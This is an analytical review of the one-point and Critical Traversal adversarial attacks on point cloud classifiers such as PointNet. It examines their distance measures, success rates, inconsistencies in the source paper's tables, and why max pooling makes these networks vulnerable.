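For example, an attacker might shift only one of a cloud's 1,024 points until it is 0.845 from the nearest original point. We assume that the nearest remaining point to the vacated position is 0.04 away.

From the changed cloud to the original, one point has a distance of 0.845 and all the others have zero, so the average is 0.845/1,024, or about 0.000825. From the original to the changed cloud, only the vacated position has a distance above zero, and the average is 0.04/1,024, or about 0.000039. The three sets of formulas give:

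| Version | Chamfer | Hausdorff |
|---|---|---|
| Tan and Kotthaus (sum of both directions) | 0.000864 | 0.845 |
| Kim and colleagues (larger direction) | 0.000825 | 0.845 |
| Xiang and colleagues (one direction, squared) | 0.000697 | 0.714 |

The first row matches the averages that Tan and Kotthaus report for their attack on PointNet. Running the calculation backwards, we multiply their Chamfer distance by 1,024 and subtract 0.845. This leaves 0.04, a plausible gap between neighbouring points on an object of this size. The shifted point was therefore about 21 times as far from the object as neighbouring points are from each other.

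The same calculation helps resolve an inconsistency in the paper. Two of its tables list the distances for this attack as 0.000845 and 0.864, with their digits swapped. Those values would leave a gap of only about 0.001, far too small for 1,024 points spread over a whole object, so the correct Hausdorff distance is almost certainly 0.845.

### What each measure misses

A single distant point barely affects the Chamfer distance, because the formula divides by the number of points. In a cloud ten times as dense, the same outlier would count for a tenth as much. Moving all 1,024 points by 0.001, which nobody would notice, gives a Chamfer distance of 0.002, more than twice what the outlier produces.

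Published results show the same effect. Tan and Kotthaus list a Chamfer distance of 0.00765 and a Hausdorff distance of 0.192 for adversarial sink, an attack that moves all 1,024 points. Its Chamfer distance is about nine times that of their one-point attack, but its Hausdorff distance is less than a quarter as large. The possible difference in formulas is too small to reverse either comparison.

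The Hausdorff distance reflects how far away the farthest outlier is, but not how many outliers there are. It is 0.845 whether one point or 500 end up that far away. Attackers who minimise one of these measures can exploit the changes it doesn't capture. When Xiang and colleagues limited the Hausdorff distance in their addition attack, it added 88 points on average, none more than 0.18 from the object. With the Chamfer distance, it added only 51, but some were as far away as 0.42. Kim and colleagues likewise found fewer outliers with Hausdorff than with Chamfer.

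Both distances can also be small when a point has moved far. If a point moves from one end of a table to the other and lands 0.01 from an original point, the Hausdorff distance is about 0.04, the size of the gap it left behind. The 0.845 in the worked example is the point's final distance from the object, and the point may have moved further than that.

Counting the changed points avoids some of these problems. The count distinguishes one outlier from 500, and it does not shrink as the cloud gets denser. On its own it is no better, because it treats a shift of 0.001 the same as a shift of 16. In Xiang and colleagues' shifting attack, about 80% of the points moved by less than 0.005, so counting every moved point would make a nearly invisible change look very large. For added points, they count only those more than 0.01 from the object, so their counts depend on that threshold.

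Readers can tell a lone outlier from a small shift of the whole surface if a study reports the number of points changed, the Hausdorff distance and the Chamfer distance. The outlier has a count of 1 and a Hausdorff distance of 0.845, for example, while the surface shift has a count of 1,024 and a Hausdorff distance of 0.001. A low Chamfer distance without the count could describe either.

### How rescaling could spread the change to every point

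Point clouds are usually scaled to a standard size before classification, often to fit a sphere of radius 1. Kim and colleagues use a unit cube for ModelNet40, and for ScanObjectNN they scale by the mean position and the farthest point. The order of scaling and attack matters. Tan and Kotthaus evidently attacked clouds after scaling them and did not rescale them, since a point 16.1 away from the object would not fit in the standard range.

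In a working system, the attacker's point could already be in the cloud when the system rescales it. The figures below are derived from the arithmetic of rescaling, not from an attack experiment. Suppose the system subtracts the mean position of all points and then divides by the largest distance from it. In a cloud of 1,024 points, moving one point to a distance r from the centre shifts the mean by only about r/1,000. But the largest distance becomes about r, so the system divides every coordinate by about r.

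After rescaling, a point at distance 2 would shrink the rest of the object to half its size. If the point in the worked example moved straight outwards from the edge of the object, it would be 1.845 from the centre, and the object would shrink to 54%. At the distances that Tan and Kotthaus report for PointNet++, the object would shrink to about a sixteenth. Moving one point would therefore change the coordinates of nearly all 1,024 points that reach the network. If the shifted point stays within the original radius, the rescaling has almost no effect.

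Outliers also cause problems in robot mapping. *An Object SLAM Framework for Association, Mapping, and High-Level Tasks* (2023) describes a system that estimates an object's centre from the mean of its points and its size from half the range of their coordinates. Outliers substantially bias both estimates, so the system looks for outliers before calculating either one. These outliers are ordinary measurement errors, and an attacker could choose a point's position to bias the estimates much more.

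Shrinking the object could be enough to change the classifier's answer. *Triangle-Net* (2020) tested a point cloud classifier on objects scaled by factors from 0.5 to 1.5, a range that includes the 54% above. Without scale normalisation, the classifier was sensitive to the object's size. The test also used random rotations and only 16 points per object, so it doesn't show how PointNet would respond to a shrunken cloud of 1,024 points. PointNet may well be sensitive to size too, because the training procedure Qi and colleagues describe rotates and jitters the shapes but keeps them at a standard size.

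Rescaling could also weaken an attack that relies on coordinates far outside the normal range, because it brings the distant point back to a distance of about 1 from the centre. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the network and the shape. An attacker who knows about the rescaling can include the division in the gradient calculation and search for a position that works after the object has shrunk.

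## How does the one-point attack work, and how often does it succeed?

Like the one-pixel attack, Tan and Kotthaus's one-point attack (OPA) changes a single unit of the input, and the change can be of any size. They replaced differential evolution, the black-box search that Su and colleagues used, with a white-box method. OPA uses gradients first to choose a point and then to find a new position for it. A run lasts at most 2,000 steps, compared with up to about 40,000 queries for a targeted one-pixel attack, although each step also requires a gradient calculation.

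The idea for the one-point attack came from a failed attempt by Tan and Kotthaus to show what PointNet had learned about cars. They adjusted the points of a car to raise its "car" score as far as possible. After 1,000 steps, the score had risen from 9.76 to 21.70, mainly because a few points had moved far outwards. If moving a few points can raise a score this much, moving a single point may be enough to lower a score.

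### Choosing the point with integrated gradients

OPA starts by giving each point an attribution, a score for how much it contributed to the network's output. The simplest attribution is the gradient, but it can miss inputs that matter, a problem known as saturation. Suppose the output equals an input x up to x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero because a small change in x has no effect, even though setting x to 0 would lower the output to 0.

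Integrated gradients avoid it by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a neutral input, called the baseline, to the actual input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

F is the score of the predicted class, x is the list of all coordinates, x′ is the baseline, and t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example above, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, the full rise in the score. In general, the attributions of all coordinates add up to the difference between the scores at the input and the baseline.

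The ranking depends on the baseline, which the paper doesn't specify. If the baseline puts every point at the centre, the factor xᵢ − xᵢ′ equals the coordinate xᵢ, so points far from the centre tend to rank higher.

The four-point cloud from the explanation of PointNet shows how the ranking works. It has the features h₁ = x + z and h₂ = 2y, and the network outputs "lamp" if the first maximum is larger than the second. Let the "lamp" score be the first maximum minus the second, or 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. With a baseline at the centre, the attributions are:

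| Point | x, y, z | Attribution for "lamp" |
|---|---|---|
| p₁ | 0.9, 0.1, 0.0 | +0.9 |
| p₂ | 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 | −0.6 |
| p₃ | 0.4, 0.2, 0.3 | 0 |
| p₄ | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 | 0 |
| Sum | | 0.3 |

Both p₁ and p₂ are critical points, so an attacker who only traces which points survive the pooling can't tell them apart. Integrated gradients show that p₁ supports "lamp" and p₂ counts against it, so OPA picks p₁.

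### Moving the point

The attack then lowers the loss

L = α × Z + β × D

where Z is the network's score for the class it originally predicted, D is the distance between the original and the changed cloud, and α and β are weights. In the main OPA experiments β is zero, so nothing keeps the point near the object. The steps are:

1. Rank all points by integrated gradients and select the one with the highest attribution.
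2. Calculate the gradient of the loss for every coordinate, then set it to zero for all other points. This is called masking.
3. Move the selected point with Adam, a standard optimisation method that adapts the step size to recent gradients.
4. After every 25 steps, compare the average class score with that of the previous 25. If it has risen, add random Gaussian noise to the point's position.
5. Stop as soon as the predicted class changes. Give up after 2,000 steps, or earlier if the score has stopped falling and no longer responds to the noise.

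Tan and Kotthaus set α to 10⁻⁶ and call it both an optimisation rate and a step size. It can't be the length of Adam's steps, since 2,000 steps of that length would change a coordinate by only about 0.002.

The four-point cloud also shows why the search needs noise. At first, p₁ can lower the "lamp" score only by reducing x + z. When x + z falls below 0.7, p₃ supplies the first maximum instead. Now p₁ supplies neither maximum, so its gradient is zero and the search is stuck while the answer is still "lamp". If noise happens to lift y above 0.3, p₁ supplies the second maximum and has a gradient again. The gradient pushes y higher, and once y passes 0.35 the second maximum exceeds 0.7 and the answer changes to "cup". (The printed rule adds noise only when the average score rises, so here it would have to count a tie as well.)

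### What the noise and the explanation method contribute

Adding noise raised the share of shapes on which Tan and Kotthaus fooled PointNet from 56.1% to almost all. The best noise weights were between 0.1 and about 0.3. Suitable noise also kept the moved point closer to the object, which they attribute to the search escaping more quickly from places where it gets stuck. Too much noise effectively gives the point a new starting position. The attack often still succeeds from there, but the point ends up further from the object.

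In a second ablation, Tan and Kotthaus kept the rest of the attack and changed how it chooses the point. They compared integrated gradients with plain gradients and with guided backpropagation, a variant that passes only positive signals back through the network:

| Method for choosing the point | Success rate (%) | Hausdorff distance |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 82.5 | 0.801 |
| Guided backpropagation | 83.4 | 0.802 |
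| Integrated gradients | 98.7 | 0.845 |

Using integrated gradients instead of plain gradients raised the success rate by about 16 percentage points, while adding noise raised it by about 43. Tan and Kotthaus dropped the one-pixel attack's evolutionary search, but their attack still depends heavily on chance.

The comparison omits the natural control, a randomly chosen point. In a pure max-pooling network, moving any non-critical point to the right position has the same effect as adding a point there. A random point might therefore work fairly well, although it would often start with a zero gradient and need noise to move. Without this control, we can't tell how much of the 82.5% depends on choosing the point carefully.

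### The Critical Traversal Attack

Some shapes are harder to attack than others, so Tan and Kotthaus also designed an attack that moves more points when a shape needs it. The Critical Traversal Attack (CTA) begins with the point that has the highest attribution. If moving it doesn't change the classifier's answer, CTA moves the top two points together, then the top three, and so on. It can continue until it includes every point with a positive attribution, but that would take a very long time. In practice, Tan and Kotthaus allowed up to 1,500 steps per round and 15,000 per shape.

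Because CTA adds no noise, its first round is close to OPA without noise, which worked on 56.1% of PointNet shapes. The remaining shapes need at least two points.

CTA finds only an upper limit on the number of points an attack needs, although Tan and Kotthaus present it as a search for the minimum. It always adds points in order of attribution, so it never tests whether the second and fifth points alone would have been enough. This limit can be loose, since OPA with noise needed only one point to fool PointNet on nearly every shape.

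### Success rates

For the main experiments, Tan and Kotthaus drew 25 test shapes at random from each of the 40 classes in ModelNet40, or at most 1,000 in total, and attacked only those that the network had classified correctly. The attacks were untargeted. Besides PointNet, PointNet++ and DGCNN, they attacked PointMLP, a newer network with 94.5% accuracy on ModelNet40. The distances in the table are average Hausdorff distances:

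| Network | OPA success (%) | OPA distance | CTA success (%) | CTA points | CTA distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 98.7 | 0.845 | 100 | 2 or 6 | 0.819 |
| PointNet++ | 99.1 | 16.1 | 99.5 | 6 | 8.90 |
| DGCNN | 90.9 | 1.69 | 100 | 3 | 1.48 |
| PointMLP | 52.9 | 1.90 | 99.8 | 13 | 0.983 |

PointNet's overall accuracy is 87.1%, so it probably classified around 870 of the 1,000 shapes correctly. OPA failed on about 11 of those. The gap between PointNet and PointNet++ is only three or four shapes and could easily be due to chance, but the lower success rates against DGCNN and PointMLP are too far from the others to be explained that way.

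PointMLP resisted the one-point attack on almost half of the shapes. Tan and Kotthaus suspect this is because of how PointMLP encodes the relative positions of neighbouring points. But CTA succeeded against it almost every time, using an average of just 13 points.

PointNet was also vulnerable on ShapeNet, where OPA succeeded on 95.1% of shapes and CTA succeeded on all of them, using an average of three points. The vulnerability is therefore not specific to ModelNet40. However, both datasets consist of clean CAD models, so these results don't measure how often the attack would work on real scans.

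The high rate for PointNet++ also depends on the random seed that determines which centres the network picks. Most of the adversarial examples stop working when the seed changes.

### Aiming at a particular class

OPA is much weaker as a targeted attack. Trying all 39 wrong classes for every shape would have taken too long, so Tan and Kotthaus tested three choices of target on PointNet: the class with the second-highest score, a random wrong class, and the class with the lowest score. The attack lowers the true class's score and raises the target's.

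| Target class | OPA success (%) | OPA distance | CTA success (%) | CTA points | CTA distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-highest score | 58.5 | 0.933 | 99.5 | 5 | 0.814 |
| Random | 20.9 | 10.8 | 97.7 | 10 | 2.31 |
| Lowest score | 6.3 | 4.80 | 99.0 | 13 | 3.06 |

The distances for OPA in the last two rows probably cover only the successful attacks. For the lowest-scoring class that is around 55 shapes, so the fall from 10.8 to 4.80 doesn't mean that this class is easier to reach. (The formulas for targeted and untargeted attacks in the paper have each other's headings, which can confuse anyone who tries to reimplement them.)

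OPA reached some wrong class for 98.7% of shapes but reached the network's second choice for only 58.5%, so the second choice is often not the easiest class to reach by moving a single point. The untargeted results also support this. Tan and Kotthaus found that "radio" was the most common wrong answer overall, and that shapes from the same class were mostly misclassified as one other class. For example, nearly every door was classified as a curtain. CTA produced a wider variety of wrong answers.

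CTA succeeded on at least 97.7% of shapes with each of the three targets. It needed more points and larger distances than the untargeted attack for the random and lowest-scoring classes, but about the same distance for the second-highest class. For comparison, Tan and Kotthaus list LG-GAN, which uses a generative network to produce the whole adversarial cloud. Its success rate was similar, at 98.3%, but its Chamfer distance was 4 to 25 times CTA's. A few distant points barely change the Chamfer distance, so this measure favours CTA.

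### Differences between tables and versions

Tan and Kotthaus revised their preprint in March 2022 and published the paper at the IEEE/CVF Winter Conference on Applications of Computer Vision (WACV) in January 2023. The published version adds PointMLP and a check of how many adversarial examples stay within the normal range of coordinates. In the abstract, the claim about moving one point changed from "almost 100% success rate" to "high success rate", presumably because the attack's success rate on PointMLP was 52.9%. The conference's web listing still has the older abstract.

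The two versions differ on which network is the most robust. In the preprint, Tan and Kotthaus argue that a fair comparison has to consider the success rate, the number of changed points and the distance together. They conclude that PointNet++ is the most stable of the three networks because the attack had to move the point almost ten times as far as on DGCNN. In the published version, they consider PointMLP the most stable.

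The argument for PointNet++ is weak because OPA doesn't search for the nearest position that works. With β at zero, the point keeps moving until the prediction changes, and a closer position may lie in a direction the search never tried. The shortest distance that would fool PointNet++ could be much smaller than the 16.1 this search found.

CTA's average number of points on PointNet is also uncertain. In the preprint, CTA needs six points and succeeds on 99.6% of shapes, with β set to zero. The published version repeats these results but lists them under β = 0.001. For β = 0, it gives new results of two points and a 100% success rate. Another table in that version repeats the new success rate and distances but lists six points.

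Someone seems to have updated this second table and missed one number, in which case two would be correct. But Tan and Kotthaus write that a small distance penalty, with β equal to α, greatly reduced the average to 3.04 points, which would be a reduction from six but an increase from two. They also recommend keeping β below eight times α, while 0.001 is a thousand times α. The average for CTA without a penalty is therefore somewhere between two and six points, and the published figures aren't enough to determine it exactly.

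### Is the shift acceptable?

Tan and Kotthaus call the shift on PointNet acceptable because it comes to 24.4% of the coordinate range per axis, by the calculation described earlier. They make this calculation only for PointNet, the network with the smallest distance. The same calculation gives 49% for DGCNN, 55% for PointMLP and 465% for PointNet++. The shift on PointNet++ is more than four times the whole range along every axis, which isn't acceptable by any ordinary standard.

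The share of adversarial examples whose coordinates stayed between −1 and 1 was 41.2% for PointNet, 13.3% for PointNet++, 13.4% for DGCNN and 8.8% for PointMLP. Most of the attacks would therefore fail in a system that rejects coordinates outside this range. Without a limit, the attack succeeds most often against PointNet++, but only about one in eight of those adversarial examples would pass such a check.

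Tan and Kotthaus ran the attack without a limit and counted afterwards how many points had stayed within the range, so these percentages don't measure the best an attacker could do within it. A search that kept the point inside the range from the start might succeed more often, because it would continue in cases where the original search had already left the range.

Later work suggests that an attacker who can move two points doesn't need such large distances to fool PointNet. Tang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Less Is More*, fooled PointNet on 87.8% of ModelNet40 shapes by shifting two points that reinforce each other's effect. Their average Hausdorff distance was 0.061, compared with 0.819 for CTA's two-point result. Some researchers report squared distances, but even if Tang and colleagues did so, their unsquared distance would be only about 0.25.

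Tan and Kotthaus answer the criticism differently, by saying that they never tried to hide the change. Most earlier attacks aim to produce a cloud that a person can't distinguish from the original, whereas Tan and Kotthaus say they want people to see what changed, so that the attack reveals how the network reaches its decision. They also don't regard OPA as a serious threat, because a simple outlier filter catches nearly all the adversarial examples.

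This answer is reasonable for a research tool, but the distance then also matters because the networks were trained on shapes with coordinates between −1 and 1. An attack that puts a point at a distance of 16 mostly shows how the network behaves on inputs unlike any in its training data, which may have little to do with how it recognises an ordinary chair.

### One-point changes as explanations

Tan and Kotthaus compare their adversarial examples to counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would have led to a different decision. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it would have approved the loan if their income had been 5,000 euros higher. They point out that an adversarial example has the same form, since it is a changed input with a different answer.

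Tan and Kotthaus argue for changing only one point because studies of category learning and working memory suggest that people understand a counterfactual more easily when it changes few things. A change to 1,000 points is a list of 3,000 numbers that nobody can interpret, but we can draw a change to one point as a path. Tan and Kotthaus plot such a path for a car that the network ends up classifying as a radio. They colour each position by the network's confidence in "car" and mark where the classification changes, so the plot shows one line through the boundary between the two classes.

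OPA also has the advantage of needing only the classifier's gradients. Other attacks use a second, generative network to create realistic shapes, and Tan and Kotthaus argue that it makes little sense to explain one opaque network with the output of another.

OPA with β at zero doesn't fully fit the comparison with counterfactuals, though, because it keeps the number of moved points small but ignores how far they move. By the paper's own definition, a counterfactual should also keep the change as small as possible. If a bank told the applicant to earn 50 million euros more, the advice would involve only one change but explain little about the bank's decision.

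When OPA turns a car into a radio, the point's path may reflect how PointNet responds to a distant point more than what separates cars from radios, because "radio" is the most common wrong label for OPA across all classes. Comparing the paths for cars with those for other shapes misclassified as radios would test this. If the points all move to similar positions, the explanation has little to do with the car.

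Some recent work on explaining point cloud classifiers questions whether explanations should be based on single points. *MiSS* (2026) argues that highlighting individual points in a cloud of thousands reveals little about which regions preserve the decision. It divides the cloud into small regions and looks for the smallest set that is enough to keep the classifier's answer. In *InfoCons*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) require that the points selected for an explanation influence the prediction and together form a part that a person would recognise. A successful one-point attack meets the first requirement, since moving the point changes the answer, but not the second, because one point isn't a recognisable part of anything. Tan and Kotthaus seem to accept some of this, as they suggest that including the parts of an object could lead to better counterfactuals.

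The one-point attack (OPA) has also been proposed as a way to evaluate explanation methods. There is usually no correct explanation to compare with, so researchers often change the inputs that a method ranks highly and see whether the prediction changes. OPA does this with the top-ranked point, and the attack should succeed more often when the explanation method is better. On this test, integrated gradients did better than plain gradients and guided backpropagation, which agrees with earlier evaluations.

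However, the test uses only the highest-ranked of the 1,024 points in each explanation, so a method could rank the other 1,023 at random and still get a perfect result. CTA would be a better test because it works down the ranking, and a good ranking should need fewer points.

### Later uses

Researchers still cite the one-point attack, mostly in work on explanation. *XAI for Point Cloud Data using Perturbations based on Meaningful Segmentation* (2025) cites it but perturbs meaningful segments of the object instead of single points. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026) applies the idea of choosing points by integrated gradients to LiDAR scenes rather than single objects, so the detector has to find objects such as cars in the full scan.

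Tan and Kotthaus released their code, but there seems to be no published replication of their success rates, including the 98.7% on PointNet. Tang and colleagues compared their own attack with six methods from 2019 to 2021 that change a limited number of points, but did not include OPA or CTA.

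## Why is one point enough to change the answer?

The one-point attack (OPA) of Tan and Kotthaus changed PointNet's answer on 98.7% of shapes. There are three likely reasons: max pooling lets a single point set the value of a feature, coordinates have no upper limit, and PointNet does not use how each point relates to its neighbours. The evidence is strongest for max pooling. Unlimited coordinates matter more for some networks than for others, and using neighbouring points protects a network less than Tan and Kotthaus suggest.

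### One extreme value among 1,024

Suppose a feature has the value 1 at all 1,024 points of a cloud, and an attacker moves one point so that its value rises to 50. The effect depends on how the network combines the values:

| Pooling | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 1 | 50 | 50 times as large |
| Mean | 1 | 1.048 | +4.8% |
| Sum | 1,024 | 1,073 | +4.8% |
| Median | 1 | 1 | None |

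The mean has no upper limit either, but a single point would need a value of 50,177 to raise it to 50. The median is the middle value in sorted order. In a real cloud the values differ, so changing one can move the median slightly, to an adjacent value in the list. An attacker would have to change about half of the points to move the median as far as they like.

### Replacing max pooling in PointNet

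Tan and Kotthaus replaced the max pooling in PointNet with each of the other operations and ran OPA on all four versions:

| Pooling | Accuracy (%) | OPA success (%) | Hausdorff distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 87.1 | 98.7 | 0.845 |
| Average | 83.8 | 44.8 | 2.96 |
| Sum | 76.7 | 16.7 | 2.53 |
| Median | 74.5 | 0.9 | 0.096 |

Replacing max pooling with median pooling almost completely stopped the attack, but it also lowered accuracy by 12.6 percentage points. This is the best evidence that max pooling makes PointNet vulnerable to a single point, since the rest of the network and the attack stayed the same.

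The small distance for median pooling comes from only about seven shapes (0.9%). These were probably so close to a boundary between classes that a small shift was enough to change the answer.

The difference between average and sum pooling is harder to explain. When every cloud has 1,024 points, the sum is always 1,024 times the average, and the next layer can cancel this factor with smaller weights, so the two versions can represent the same classifiers. The gap of 28 percentage points must come from what each network learned in training. A second training run might give a different gap, so moderate differences in the table are weak evidence, but variation between training runs can hardly explain a fall from 98.7% to 0.9%.

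Dilution only partly explains the average-pooling result. One point has about a thousandth of the influence on an average that it can have on a maximum, yet the successful shifts were only 3.5 times as long as with max pooling. Averages probably vary less from shape to shape than maxima do, so a classifier trained on averages has to respond to smaller differences.

*On the Lipschitz Continuity of Set Aggregation Functions and Neural Networks* (2025) provides separate evidence without using an attack. Its experiment took the point with the largest norm in the whole dataset and added it to every ModelNet40 test shape. Accuracy fell by 20.1 percentage points with max pooling and by 2.0 with mean pooling. The point came from a real shape and nobody had optimised its position, so max pooling is a weakness even without extreme coordinates. OPA's much higher success rate shows how much an attacker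 gains by searching for a position.

Ordinary damage to a scan can have a similar effect. *Point-Selection Fine-Tuning Framework for Robust Point Cloud Classification* (2026) describes earlier work, Refocusing, which found that the most influential points under pooling are often corrupted outliers. Reducing their influence can make the network more robust.

### Does it help to rely on more points?

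Tan and Kotthaus offer a different explanation for their pooling results. They suggest that a network is safer if it bases its answer on many points, because each one then matters less. To test this, they calculated the attribution of every point with integrated gradients and measured how unequal the attributions were with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ | |aᵢ| − |aⱼ| | / (2n²ā)

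Here aᵢ is the attribution of point i, n is the number of points, and ā is the average of the absolute attributions. G is 0 if all points contribute equally and close to 1 if one point out of many contributes everything. The four-point cloud used earlier had attributions of 0.9, −0.6, 0 and 0, which gives a G of 0.55. The maximum G is 0.75 for four points and 0.999 for 1,024 points.

| Pooling | Gini coefficient | Points with positive attribution | Points in the top fifth of the scale | OPA success (%) |
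|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.91 | 397 | 1.5 | 98.7 |
| Average | 0.53 | 719 | 6.7 | 44.8 |
| Sum | 0.49 | 868 | 11.9 | 16.7 |
| Median | 0.57 | 548 | 2.4 | 0.9 |

The first three rows fit the explanation, but the median doesn't. Its attributions are slightly more concentrated than those for average pooling, so OPA should have succeeded on a little more than 44.8% of shapes, but it succeeded on 0.9%. Tan and Kotthaus call the median an exception and point out that it is insensitive to extreme values. But sensitivity to extreme values also explains why max pooling did worst, so the spread of attribution adds little to the explanation.

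Attribution is also the wrong quantity for predicting this attack, because it measures how much a point contributes from its current position, while the attack depends on the effect the point could have elsewhere. In a pure max-pooling network, a non-critical point may contribute nothing and still change the answer once the attacker moves it, just as a newly added point could.

How concentrated the attributions are also depends on the attribution method. Tayyub, Sarmad and Schönborn, in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Point Clouds using Gradient-based Visualisations*, found that plain gradients marked only a handful of points as relevant, while their own method highlighted whole parts of an object. Tan and Kotthaus used one method throughout, so their four Gini coefficients are comparable with each other, but PointNet's 0.91 could differ under another method.

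*3D-ANC* (2025) gives a more general reason for the weakness of point cloud classifiers. It plots the features of unmodified shapes and finds that different classes overlap, both in the standard PointNet and in versions with added defences. If classes are hard to separate, a smaller change can push a shape across the boundary between them. This may well help attacks in general, but it doesn't explain the results of the pooling experiment. The median version had the lowest accuracy, so its classes were probably no better separated, but OPA almost never fooled it.

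### Median pooling fails against many small shifts

The median protects the network only while most of the values stay the same. If an attacker raises all 1,024 values by 5%, the median rises by 5% as well.

Sun, Koenig and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks*, tested different types of pooling against this kind of attack. They used adversarial training, which means that they attacked the network throughout its training and taught it to classify the modified shapes correctly. They then attacked the finished network with up to 200 steps of gradient-based search, which could change every coordinate by up to 0.05. The results for PointNet on ModelNet40 were:

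| Pooling | Accuracy on clean shapes (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 80.5 | 16.1 |
| Sum | 76.3 | 25.1 |
| Median | 84.6 | 7.5 |
| DeepSym | 82.7 | 33.6 |

The median, which was the best against one shifted point, was the worst here. Sun and colleagues found that an attack needs many more steps to raise the error of a median-pooling network. The seven steps they used during training were too few to find the most damaging examples, so the network never learned to resist them. Max pooling causes trouble in training for a different reason. For each feature, only the point with the largest value receives a gradient, so the network learns nothing from the other 1,023 points.

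Sun and colleagues' own method, DeepSym, sorts each feature's values from largest to smallest and feeds them to a small network. With a more compute-intensive form of adversarial training and no random rotations, it reached 47.0% accuracy under attack, 28.5 percentage points more than max pooling.

These results don't show how DeepSym would handle a single distant point. With suitable weights, it can reproduce max pooling exactly, so its design doesn't rule out the same weakness. Whether a trained version has that weakness depends on how much weight it gives to the largest value in the list.

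### How much depends on unlimited coordinates?

The experiment that inspired OPA used activation maximisation to raise a "car" score, which pushed a few points far outwards. Tan and Kotthaus also tried starting with all points at zero and with an average of the test shapes instead of a car. Within a few steps, the distances between the changed cloud and its starting shape became extremely unequal, with a Gini coefficient close to 1. The few distant points accounted for nearly all of the positive attribution in the final clouds.

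PointNet's structure explains why moving a point outwards works so well. Its layers are linear apart from an operation called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. If we ignore the alignment networks, each feature eventually either stays constant or grows linearly with distance as a point moves away in a straight line. The training shapes are all small, so training does little to control these values far from the object. Max pooling then passes the largest value of each feature to the classifier.

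Unlimited values can't be the whole explanation, though. On ResNet18, which classified 99% of the MNIST digits correctly before the attack, OPA's success rate was 1.2% within the normal range of pixel values and 51.7% without a limit. The rates were much higher on PointNet, at about 41% and 98.7%.

The lack of a limit on the coordinates probably matters more for PointNet++ than for PointNet. OPA moved its points about 19 times as far from the object on PointNet++, so a limit might have made it far less successful.

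Part of the remaining gap between the image network and PointNet may come from pooling. Standard ResNet18 averages its final features over the whole image, and its unlimited success rate of 51.7% is close to the 44.8% for PointNet with average pooling. The datasets are too different for the comparison to prove much, but it suggests that the type of pooling could matter more than whether the input is an image or a point cloud.

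Tan and Kotthaus also attribute the gap to convolutional filters, which cover several pixels at once and so reduce each pixel's influence on the result, whereas PointNet processes every point separately.

### Do neighbouring points protect a network?

If the lack of neighbourhood information were the main problem, PointNet++, DGCNN and PointMLP should resist OPA, because they all combine features from nearby points. Tan and Kotthaus found some support for this when they tested whether adversarial examples made for one network also fooled the others. PointNet++, DGCNN and PointMLP mostly withstood the examples made for PointNet. PointNet++ also withstood those made for DGCNN and PointMLP, but the examples made for PointNet++ fooled both of these networks.

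They argue that a neighbourhood spreads one point's contribution over several others, so a modest shift has little effect on the group. PointNet, by contrast, amounts to a DGCNN in which each point's only neighbour is itself. They also attribute PointNet++'s resistance to the way it groups points at several scales.

In direct attacks, by contrast, OPA succeeded on 99.1% of shapes against PointNet++ and 90.9% against DGCNN, although it moved the points further than on PointNet. Combining neighbours may therefore reduce the effect of small shifts, but it doesn't stop large ones. In DGCNN, a distant point still has 20 neighbours, and the network calculates features from the differences in position between the point and those neighbours. The further away the point is, the larger these differences are. PointMLP was more resistant, with OPA succeeding on 52.9% of shapes, but moving the centre of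 a group can also badly distort its relative-position features.

Low transfer is weak evidence that a network is robust. OPA stops as soon as the predicted class changes, so most of its adversarial examples are probably only just across the decision boundary, and another network's boundary will be in a slightly different place. Even when only the random seed for choosing the group centres changed, just 9.4% of the examples still fooled the same PointNet++ and 17.8% the same PointMLP.

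The size of the shifts could also explain why examples made for PointNet++ fooled other networks but not the other way round. Its adversarial points were about ten times as far from the object as those made for DGCNN, and an outlier that far away may confuse almost any network.

Xiang and colleagues tested their attacks on a second PointNet with different starting weights. Only 5.5% of their point-shifting attacks still worked on it, compared with 3.9% on PointNet++ and 1.9% on DGCNN, so most of the loss occurred without any change of architecture. By contrast, attacks that added three clusters of points worked much more often on the second PointNet (48.3%) than on PointNet++ (8.9%) or DGCNN (16.9%). Using neighbouring points may well have helped PointNet++ and DGCNN resist the clusters, but these attacks were made for PointNet, and the result may not apply to a single point.

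### Are point cloud networks more fragile than image networks?

Tan and Kotthaus say that point cloud networks appear more vulnerable than convolutional image networks. They compare OPA's 98.7% success rate on PointNet with the one-pixel attack's highest rate, 71.66%, but describe the comparison as rough.

The comparison between the one-pixel attack and the one-point attack (OPA) is too rough to support the claim. The one-pixel attack kept colours within the normal range and used only the network's outputs, while OPA had no such limit and used gradients. OPA also had more wrong answers to aim for, with 39 wrong classes in ModelNet40 compared with nine in CIFAR-10. The figure for images comes from the noisier Kaggle data. On clean images, the one-pixel attack fooled the weakest network 35.2% of the time, which isn't far below the 41% of shapes on which OPA fooled PointNet with a point inside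 the normal range.

Xiang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with MNIST. They used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel by the same amount ε in the direction that increases the error, to attack LeNet, a small convolutional network. Then they converted the attacked images to black and white, sampled 256 points from each digit, and gave these points to a PointNet. The accuracies, in percent, were:

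| ε | LeNet | LeNet on black-and-white images | PointNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.2 | 98.9 | 99.0 |
| 0.2 | 35.5 | 93.3 | 98.1 |
| 0.4 | 12.0 | 75.4 | 94.1 |
| 0.5 | 9.0 | 28.0 | 63.8 |

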